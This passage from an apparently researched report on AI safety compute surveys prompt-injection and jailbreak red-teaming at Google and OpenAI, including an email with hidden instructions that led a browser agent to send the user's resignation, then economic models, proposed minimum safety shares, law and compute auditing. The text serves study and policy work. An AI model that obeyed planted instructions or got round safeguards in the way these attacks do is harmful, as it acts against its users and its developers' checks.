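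The researchers first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They note that without new attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

Attacks designed for a particular defence are not always stronger than older attacks, though. When the researchers tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, the tailored attacks did at least as well as the older ones in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight, so a careful tester has to try both kinds.

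#### A warning in the prompt did more than the training

One of those eight defences was a warning, placed after the untrusted material, that told the model not to reveal private information. It needs no training and adds only a little text to each prompt. In the calendar test, it worked far better against TAP than adversarial training did.

| Defence in the calendar test | Success of TAP |
|---|---|
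| Gemini 2.0 with no defence | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 with the warning | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 with the warning | 6.2% |

The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private details, for instance with an airline. Still, most of the protection came from the added text, and someone who knew only that the finished product resisted 94% of these attacks might wrongly attribute it to the training compute.

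The training didn't noticeably harm Gemini's general usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard at launch, whereas the low-compute adversarial training described earlier often made small open models refuse harmless requests. Shi and colleagues don't report how much compute the fine-tuning took.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent can click, type and send messages for a user. Before choosing an attack, the attacker can try a draft on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

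In one demonstration, an attacker wrote an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

When the attacker finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, concentrating on the cases where the agent currently fails. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and the model's written instructions. In December 2025 it released a version of the agent trained this way. It didn't publish the compute, the length of the search or the success rate before and after. It conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

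#### GPT-Red

By July 2026, OpenAI had developed a larger attacker called GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI trained it together with a varied group of defending models on a wide range of scenarios. As one side improves, the other trains against a stronger opponent. OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training its commercial models.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with compute on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs, an amount it calls unprecedented for work done purely to improve safety, but it gives no number. If a large post-training run uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, the ratio DeepSeek reported for V3.2, and pretraining takes 10^26 FLOP, then GPT-Red would have taken about 10^25 FLOP, or around $22 million at the earlier prices.

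The robustness share depends heavily on whether it includes the compute used for the attacker that supplied the model's training examples. If a model used 100 units of compute for pretraining, 10 for post-training and 10 for the attacker, the attacker alone would account for 10 of the 120 units, or about 8%. Howe and colleagues counted the search for attacks as defender compute, so including the attacker would be consistent with their experiments. However, OpenAI can use the same attacker on many models, and dividing its compute among them would lower each model's share.

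OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as its best commercial model had four months earlier. In a direct injection, users themselves try to override the model's rules, which are set by OpenAI or a business.

The gain didn't extend to every kind of robustness. In a separate test of jailbreaks without the outer safeguards, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. Its rate of safe responses to the most dangerous biology prompts fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, while it refused fewer harmless biology requests. So even a very large investment may mainly improve a model against the kinds of attack the developer practises on.

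#### 700,000 GPU-hours of searching

OpenAI did publish a figure for another part of its red teaming. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's older A100 chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, a little under a third of that of the chip in the earlier price calculations. At 25% of peak speed, the search used

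$$700{,}000 \times 3600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.25 \approx 2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

On the newer chip this would take about 220,000 GPU-hours and cost about $440,000. That is 44 times as much chip time as DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training, but only 0.2% of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.6's training compute, so the true percentage is unknown. The figure covers compute used for testing, which belongs in OpenAI's safety share. It would count toward a model's robustness share only to the extent that OpenAI trained the model on what the search found.

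OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to measure the damage from its best jailbreak. Sol normally solved 83.6% of the tasks. With the jailbreak and no blocking, it solved 83.0%, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak solved 10%, and this fell to 0% after OpenAI's fixes.

The zero applies only to the attack that OpenAI had just fixed. Four private red-teaming firms also tested the system, starting on June 3, about five weeks before the system card came out. OpenAI reports that it fixed everything they found. The UK AI Security Institute still found new universal jailbreaks within hours. Its testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and could watch the monitoring model's reasoning, which an ordinary attacker can't do. Even so, skilled people can evidently find failures that a large automated search misses.

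### Scores depend on the number of attempts

OpenAI's system card also reports how often the model resisted known prompt injections in two tests. One test covers connectors, which link a chatbot to services such as a user's email. The other uses stronger attacks hidden in search results and the output of other tools.

| Model | Connectors | Search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
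| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

This is rapid improvement, and Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, did slightly better. But OpenAI doesn't state the number of attempts for these scores, and the attacks were already known. Google's experience with Gemini suggests that attacks developed against the new models would succeed more often. OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red are more demanding in this respect. In those tests, the attacker can send only one final message, and OpenAI reports the average success rate per attempt.

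Gray Swan estimates the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026, its estimates were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, ten would raise those chances to 13% and 44%, and a person can make many more than ten in an afternoon.

Developers can also limit attempts by banning people who keep trying, and OpenAI's plan for GPT-5.6 relies partly on this. A serious attack on a computer network takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and each one gives the system another chance to detect the attack.

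In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to pay to get reliable help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. This price reflects both the number of attempts and the cost of each. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

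A model that held in this test can still be broken. The UK AI Security Institute had broken GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards that same month, though it and FAR.AI may have had different access, and OpenAI had been fixing problems in between. The comparison between developers is still useful because FAR.AI treated all four models alike. It shows that products on sale could already have much better protection than the weakest companies offer.

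### Why nobody can calculate a return on compute

Published red teaming doesn't show how much an extra GPU-hour of robustness training helps, because it reports neither how much training compute the developer added nor how much harder that made the system to break.

Companies usually change several defences at once. GPT-5.6 had new safety training, GPT-Red, classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and an updated monitoring system. OpenAI reports that Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. It also admits that the safeguards hinder some legitimate users, so part of the gain came from stricter blocking, which takes no extra compute. The UK AI Security Institute likewise attributes the improvement in biology safeguards to safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

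Gemini 2.5 was adversarially trained, but it was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues think the greater capability made natural-language attacks work better. The same training on the older model might have looked more effective.

Red teamers also improve between tests. Some outside firms have worked with OpenAI over many launches, and they bring what they learned to each new model. If a second model is twice as robust but the testers have become twice as fast, the recorded time will be the same. Changes in the testers' access also affect the recorded time, and OpenAI gave the testers of GPT-5.6 more information than ever before.

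Companies choose which results to release. OpenAI's account of its GPT-5.6 safeguards is a public summary of an internal report and omits details that might help attackers. OpenAI did publish some unflattering results, including the Institute's jailbreaks. But a company that tests many attacks can make the same system look strong or weak by choosing which results to report.

A developer could remove most of these problems by training two copies of one model with different amounts of robustness compute and using the same classifiers on both. Testers who didn't know which copy they had could record how long each took to break. They would need to repeat the test many times, since luck can determine whether a jailbreak takes minutes or hours.

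## Economic models of how much to spend

To decide how many GPU-hours to use for robustness, a developer has to estimate how much robustness each GPU-hour adds, how much damage a failure would cause, and what else the compute could do.

The image classifiers described earlier have the best-measured curve of diminishing returns. At the prices used before, the record training run cost about $3,150. Using ten times the compute would cost another $28,000 and lower the predicted failure rate under attack from 26.4% to 24.0%. If the classifier will face one attack, the extra training is worth buying when a failure would cost more than about $1.2 million. The next tenfold increase would cost $284,000 and lower the failure rate by another 1.8 percentage points, so it is worth buying only if a failure would cost more than about $16 million. A developer who would lose $10 million from a failure should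 therefore stop after the first increase.

Economists have modeled how much to spend on computer security and on reducing AI risk. Their models measure spending in dollars, shares of GDP or compute for safety research, but none measures the compute used to make an AI model robust.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect something like a customer list. Suppose an attack is certain to come, succeeds with probability *v* if the company does nothing, and costs the company *L* when it succeeds. In one of the curves they studied, spending *z* lowers the probability of a breach to *v*/(α*z* + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. The company's expected loss plus its spending is then

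$$\frac{vL}{\alpha z+1} + z$$

The total is lowest when the last dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

$$\frac{\alpha vL}{(\alpha z+1)^2} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad z = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha vL}-1}{\alpha}$$

With a *v* of 0.5, a loss of $100 million and an α of one per million dollars, the best budget is √50 − 1, or about $6.1 million. The first million halves the probability of a breach and saves $25 million on average. The sixth saves $1.2 million, and a seventh would save only $0.9 million, less than it costs. At the best budget, the company still has a 7.1% chance of a breach.

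The company would expect to lose $50 million without any protection, and it should spend about 12% of that. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of curves, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, which is $18.4 million here. For the curve in this example, the maximum is 25%.

The best budget depends heavily on α:

| α, per million dollars | Breach probability after the first $1 million | Best budget | Breach probability at that budget |
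|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | $2.1 million | 2.2% |
| 1 | 25% | $6.1 million | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 45.5% | $12.4 million | 22.4% |
| 0.01 | 49.5% | nothing | 50% |

The best amount to spend is small when a defence is very productive, because a little is enough, and zero when it is so unproductive that it isn't worth buying. A developer who knows only that more spending helps can't tell which row of the table applies. Nobody has published the equivalent of α for commercial chatbots.

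The formula also gives an amount of money rather than a share of compute. A budget of $6.1 million is 2.7% of a $225 million training run but 27% of a $22.5 million run. The right share would be the same for both developers only if the smaller developer's potential losses were also lower by the right proportion.

### When the 37% ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling held for every curve that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. The counterexample starts from a curve on which enough spending removes the risk completely:

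$$v\left(1-\frac{z}{b}\right)^k \quad \text{for } z<b$$

Here *b* is the price of complete protection. When *k* is just above 2, the best budget can be almost 50% of the expected loss, and the curve satisfies all the original conditions after a small change to its tail. Without one technical smoothness condition, *k* can approach 1 and the best budget can approach 100% of the expected loss.

At exactly 1, every dollar removes the same amount of risk. If complete protection cost $45 million in the example above, each million spent would reduce the expected loss by about $1.1 million, and the company should spend all $45 million, or 90% of its expected loss.

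*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with a condition under which the ceiling does hold. No extra dollar may remove a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Robustness training may not meet this condition. If an attacker can choose among several methods that work, blocking the first few may hardly lower the risk, while blocking the last one lowers it a great deal.

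### Attackers who try again

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat constant, but a real attacker can respond to a better defence by making more attempts. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who sees the defence and then decides how many attempts to make. If each attempt costs *c* and works with probability *p*, and a success is worth *G*, the attacker chooses the number of attempts *n* that maximises

$$G\,[1-(1-p)^n] - cn$$

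Suppose that in the example an attempt costs the attacker $10,000 and a success is worth $1 million to them. If the company has spent $6.1 million, each attempt has a 7.1% chance of working. The attacker does best to make about 27 attempts, which gives an 86% chance of at least one success. If the company had spent nothing, about six attempts would have given a 99% chance, so the budget that looked sufficient against a single attempt does little to protect the company against a persistent attacker.

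The attacker gives up only when *p* falls to 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*), which is just under 1% here. Lowering it that far costs about $49 million, and this budget minimizes the company's total costs. But if an attempt cost only $1,000, deterrence would cost about $500 million, five times the loss, and the company would do best to spend nothing on this defence. Ebel and Mitra found similar jumps in the best budget when they varied the system's initial vulnerability, and found that it is generally well above the one from the Gordon–Loeb model.

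Attempting an attack on a chatbot often costs a few dollars or less, so training alone will rarely deter an attacker who stands to gain a lot. Banning accounts helps by making each attempt more expensive. Red teams have started to estimate what an attack costs, but the economic model also requires the value of a success to the attacker. Nobody has measured that value, and it may have no dollar amount if the attacker wants to hurt people.

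### Harm to other people

The Gordon–Loeb model covers only the company's own losses. If a chatbot helps a criminal rob strangers, the developer may lose some customers or face a lawsuit, but most of the harm falls on people who had no part in setting the developer's budget.

Suppose a breach would cost other people $900 million on top of the company's $100 million. A company that cares only about its own profits would still spend $6.1 million. Using the full $1 billion in the formula gives a best budget of $21.4 million. The extra $15.3 million would lower the chance of a breach from 7.1% to 2.2% and save $48 million on average, but $43 million of that would go to outsiders, so the company has no reason to spend the extra money.

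This is the main economic argument for making developers spend more than they would choose to, whether through liability, taxes or a required minimum. It is weaker if extra safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests, because that hurts the model's users. It is also weaker because attackers can switch to a less robust product, and FAR.AI broke two of four leading models for under $300 each. One company's spending may therefore move the harm elsewhere without reducing it, which is a reason to apply any requirement to all the developers an attacker could turn to.

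Gordon and Loeb deliberately excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets from their model. They assume that a company cares only about average results, which they consider unrealistic when a single loss could be enormous. A company that wanted to avoid large losses would spend more than their formula recommends.

### Gan's model of safety compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a catastrophic loss directly. In the model, a regulator wants an AI company to use more compute for safety research and must decide whether to take it from the compute that serves customers or from capability research.

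The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the company's compute doubles every six months. The company initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety research therefore gets 9% of research compute, somewhat more than the 6% Anthropic estimated for its own R&D.

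Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi_0\,10^{F}\sqrt{xK}$$

where *K* is total compute, *x* is the share for capability research and φ₀ is a constant. The factor 10^*F* means that AI makes research ten times as fast by the end. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress to 71% of its previous rate, not to half. Compute keeps growing in the meantime, so the company finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18.

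Safety knowledge *S* grows at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

where *s* is the safety share and σ is 0.086 a month. Half of the learning at the initial share requires no dedicated compute, since a company also learns from watching its models in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The danger at any moment is

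$$\lambda = \left[h(F)+k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term, *h*, is the risk of running a model at a given level of capability, and it builds up as long as the company stays at that level. The second, *k*, is the risk of each step up in capability. Slower progress prolongs the first kind of risk but gives safety knowledge more time to reduce both. At the initial safety share, safety knowledge halves the danger about every eight months. If *H* is the total of λ over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

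#### Customers or capability research

Moving compute to safety reduces danger more if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Under a policy that gives 14.8% of compute to safety and 35.2% to customers, the reduction from one more unit of safety compute is 25% larger. However, each percentage point moved from capability research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days, and customers wait longer for the best models.

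Customers may also have to wait for more compute, because Gan assumes that capability research stops at the end and frees its chips. The customers' share rises to 95% if those chips can serve them immediately, and returns to 45% if not. The table shows how much danger the extra safety compute removes for each unit of services that customers lose.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Freed chips can serve customers | Freed chips cannot |
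|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

So customers should give up the compute in the first case and capability research in the second. More generally, capability research is the better source when

$$\sqrt{\frac{i_c}{i}} - 1 < 0.34$$

Here *i* is the customers' share of compute during the takeoff period and *i*_c is their share afterwards. The left-hand side is how much the value of their services jumps when the period ends, since Gan assumes this value grows with the square root of compute. When *i* is 35.2%, the two sides are equal if *i*_c is 63.5%.

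Reasonable changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking compute from it delays it so little that the compute should come from there in either case. Gan thinks Anthropic is probably above that level, though the 73% in its accounts includes free users. Capability research would also be the better source in either case if the value of services grew with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root. The choice of root is a judgement about what customers value.

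#### Spending early

Safety knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, whereas knowledge gained in the last month protects almost nothing. Customers lose less from early cuts too, because the company then has less compute and weaker models to offer them. In the baseline, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{s}{i} = -\frac{2\lambda}{A} - g + 2r - \mu\frac{dF}{dt}$$

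where *A* is the danger still to come, *g* is the growth rate of compute, *r* is the discount rate and μ is how fast the quality of service rises with capability. Only discounting pushes toward later spending, and at 3% a year it is small. As long as neither share hits a limit, the ratio falls by at least 10% a month. The order could reverse if safety research became more than three times as productive during the period.

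Each policy below the first row costs customers 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, about two months' worth.

| Policy | Safety share of total compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant extra safety compute from customers | 14.8% | 58% |
| Early extra safety compute from customers | over a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through | 51% |

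If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the early policy reduces it to 14%. Letting the regulator also cut capability research improves the 51% figure by less than one percentage point.

#### Where the probabilities come from

These percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well and can't be used as evidence for that claim. To replace these assumptions, someone would have to measure how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of losing control of AI.

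The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger instead continues at its final level and fades only as safety knowledge grows, a constant safety share of 14.5% leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

The catastrophe in this economic model is a loss of human control over AI, and the safety compute goes to research. The model doesn't include jailbreak attempts, so its results don't give a share for adversarial training. Its argument for spending early doesn't directly apply to adversarial training either, because it assumes safety knowledge never loses its value, whereas a developer has to repeat adversarial training for each new AI model and update it as attacks change. The argument applies better to research into better defences, because later AI models can use the findings.

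### Jones on national spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of a country's income should go to preventing AI from causing human extinction. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person.

If *q* is the share of income a country spends on prevention, the best choice satisfies

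$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

where δ is the risk, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for *V*, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income.

The full calculation gives much larger numbers. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

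Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average best share was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. The best share was zero in 33% of the runs, mostly those with a very low risk or very ineffective spending. If spending in the baseline were a fifth as effective, the best amount would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

Many studies estimate the value of a life, but the effectiveness of spending, which matters most to a developer choosing a compute budget, is an assumption. For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, while Anthropic's safety compute cost at most about $540 million in the first half of 2026, by the earlier estimate. Jones's argument suggests that total spending on AI risk may be far too low, but we can't tell from it how much of any increase should go to compute, let alone to robustness training.

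### Races between companies

Gan and Jones each model a single decision-maker. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models several companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more companies, the companies put a larger share of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

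With enough competitors, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an invented example, five companies race for a prize worth 100 to the winner, with a 30% chance of a disaster in which every company loses 300. Even a company certain to win the race can expect only 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. A company that drops out while the others carry on at the same risk can expect −90. If it stays, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and can expect 0.7 × 20 − 90, or −76. Each company therefore does better by staying in, although all five would be better off if nobody raced.

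In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger depends on the number of competitors. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, that companies with few competitors may use extra resources for both safety and speed. A limit on compute could then make AI less safe. When there are many competitors, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

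Competition looks less harmful in other models. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that it can make companies release products too early but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experience. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced companies can both pause without a government order, provided they haven't gone too far beyond what is safe. Safety in that model improves at a fixed rate regardless of what the companies spend, so the model can't be used to recommend a compute share.

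None of these papers measures how much safety work a company gives up when a new rival appears. Researchers could estimate this if several companies published comparable safety shares over several years, but Anthropic's figure for one week in July is not enough.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a way for a company to gain by spending more on safety. If it can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every company better off. A promised share of compute could serve as that commitment, but only if rivals could check it, and they had no way to check OpenAI's 20% pledge.

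## Proposals for a minimum safety share, and the objections

Since 2023, several groups have proposed that AI companies devote a minimum share of their money or compute to safety. The figures range from 5% to a third, but they are shares of different totals. The proposals all cover a company's safety work as a whole, and none sets a minimum for the compute used to make a single model robust.

### The proposed numbers

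In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues made the best-known proposal. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. The share is measured in money rather than compute, so it covers salaries as well as chips. They pointed out that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and listed robustness among the unsolved research problems. Chinese and Western scientists had already asked leading developers for the same share in October 2023, at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held near Oxford. Neither group calculated how much this spending would reduce the risk.

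Later proposals set the safety share as a percentage of compute. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government require each leading company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work whose code and results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Lifland and Halstead work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose illustrative 75% risk figure Gan used.

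The invented company from the first section, with 2,000 units of compute a year, would have to raise its safety work from 60 units to 500. That would leave 100 units for capability research, less than the 120 it used for its last main training run.

Most of the slowdown comes from the customer minimum, which Lifland and colleagues think would be enough by itself. They would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capability research, and raise it once the scheme worked. They want aggressive limits to begin roughly when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI.

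In November, Dean and Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, proposed audited disclosures of how companies use their compute, followed by a cap on capability research. They illustrate the change with an example company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
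| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap on capability research doesn't guarantee a minimum share for safety, because a company could comply by giving all the freed compute to customers. In the example, customers get 32 of the 46 percentage points that the company frees. Even so, other R&D rises from about 6% of R&D compute to over a third, close to what the scientists wanted. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They expect that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

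*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes tying the share to capability, with the share continuing to rise beyond 205 points. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The 25% is the midpoint of the 20% to 30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often devote to safety. To relate AI to nuclear accidents, ptd compares the $700 billion in damage from Chernobyl with the $3 billion to $6 billion lost in the 2026 Binance hack, and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 ECI points. Chernobyl was 117 to 233 times as costly, which is about 7 to 8 doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding those points to 169 gives an ECI of 203 to 208. ptd acknowledges that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified.

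Even with better numbers, the nuclear comparison would give little support to a rule about spending. Regulators tell plant owners what a reactor must withstand, and the 20% to 30% of the bill that goes to safety is a result of those requirements.

| Proposal | Figure | Share of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists (2023 and 2024) | At least a third for safety | AI R&D budget, in money | Immediately |
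| Lifland and colleagues | At least 25% for published safety work, starting near 5% | All compute | In full when AI can automate software engineering |
| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% for capability research | All compute | From January 2027 |
| ptd | 25% for safety, then more | Compute, with no total specified in the headline demand | By 205 ECI points |

All of these proposals would be large changes. If Anthropic splits its compute evenly between R&D and customers, a minimum of 25% of total compute would be about eight times the safety share it estimated for July.

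### What the law requires

Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor the two best-known US state laws on frontier AI set a minimum share.

The EU code, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks. They must also give the people responsible for this work appropriate resources, including compute, but the code specifies no percentage. It requires safeguards to be robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, but doesn't specify how much compute or money an attacker is assumed to have.

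California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for safety plans and incident reports. A company could comply with either law while using 1% of its compute for safety, as long as it described its practices truthfully.

These rules do use compute to decide which developers they cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the EU presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* examines this use of training compute. The thresholds measure the size of a training run, not how the developer divided the compute.

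Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation in November 2026. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures sets a minimum share of compute for safety. Gan notes that Amodei has argued for using the time gained by slower development on safety research, but a delay alone would not oblige a company to do so.

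### How auditors could check a share

Dean and Larsen describe four steps that would let outsiders check a promise like OpenAI's 20% pledge:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person responsible. For research jobs it also records the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, estimates how much compute sat idle, and sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else. AI systems do some of the sorting and people do the rest.
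3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

With reports every two weeks, a company would find it harder to choose a favourable period than with a one-off figure like Anthropic's 6%.

The auditor has to establish that the company used its known chips as it claims and that it has no others. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI development needs both checks. Otherwise, a company could obey the rule on the chips auditors can see and break it elsewhere, for instance on rented machines. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a ban on using new models for AI research.

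Chips are easier to count than most inputs to research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. It also warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

Dean and Larsen don't think their four basic steps would work against determined cheating, but they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, the error would matter little for a 70% customer minimum. But it would be larger than the 4% that their example company uses for other R&D, so auditors could verify a large safety share much more easily than a small one.

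Agreements between rival states would need tighter checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* discusses rules that the United States and China might negotiate, and says that verifying only aggregate figures, such as the fraction of compute used for training, would probably not be enough.

Auditors also need to be independent. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports concern about close ties between AI companies and some evaluators, who share investors and funders. Companies also now run thousands of partly autonomous agents, whose work is hard to review in real time. Auditors can examine logs of that work later, but logs don't make the auditors more independent.

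### What counts as capability research

An auditor can measure GPU-hours precisely and still not know what to call them. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capability research:

- Limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially.
- This should remain true when companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the limit.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

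A definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety and outside customers have access to models. Customer access spreads power and information about what the models can do. If their version proves too hard to apply, they would stop exempting narrow safety work, narrow product development, or both. They are willing to ignore work that uses little compute, since misclassifying it would hardly affect the total.

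Several defences described earlier show how hard it is to apply Dean and Larsen's rule that any work which improves capability counts, whatever it does for safety.

| Work | Contribution to safety | Possible contribution to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Training a browser agent to ignore planted instructions | Attackers find it harder to hijack | Customers can trust it with more tasks |
| Filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining data | The model has less to reveal | O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did slightly better on general tests |
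| Training an automated attacker such as GPT-Red | It finds weaknesses before criminals do | Its training methods may improve other agents |
| Testing a model's hacking skills | The developer learns what safeguards it needs | The same tests can guide training that improves those skills |

A strict reading would count the first two rows as capability research, because Dean and Larsen list data filtering among its central examples and make no exception for filtering that removes dangerous knowledge. Safeguard classifiers have their own category.

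Under a cap, adversarial training that also makes a model more useful would compete with capability research for 15% of compute, while a classifier that checks the finished model's answers would not. A company near its limit would therefore have a reason to move its defences from training to run time. The effect would be small for methods that use a few thousandths of pretraining compute or less, but larger for a project on the scale of GPT-Red. If a minimum safety share also excluded such training, the training would count towards the company's cap without helping it meet the minimum.

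### Objections and replies

#### Spending is not safety

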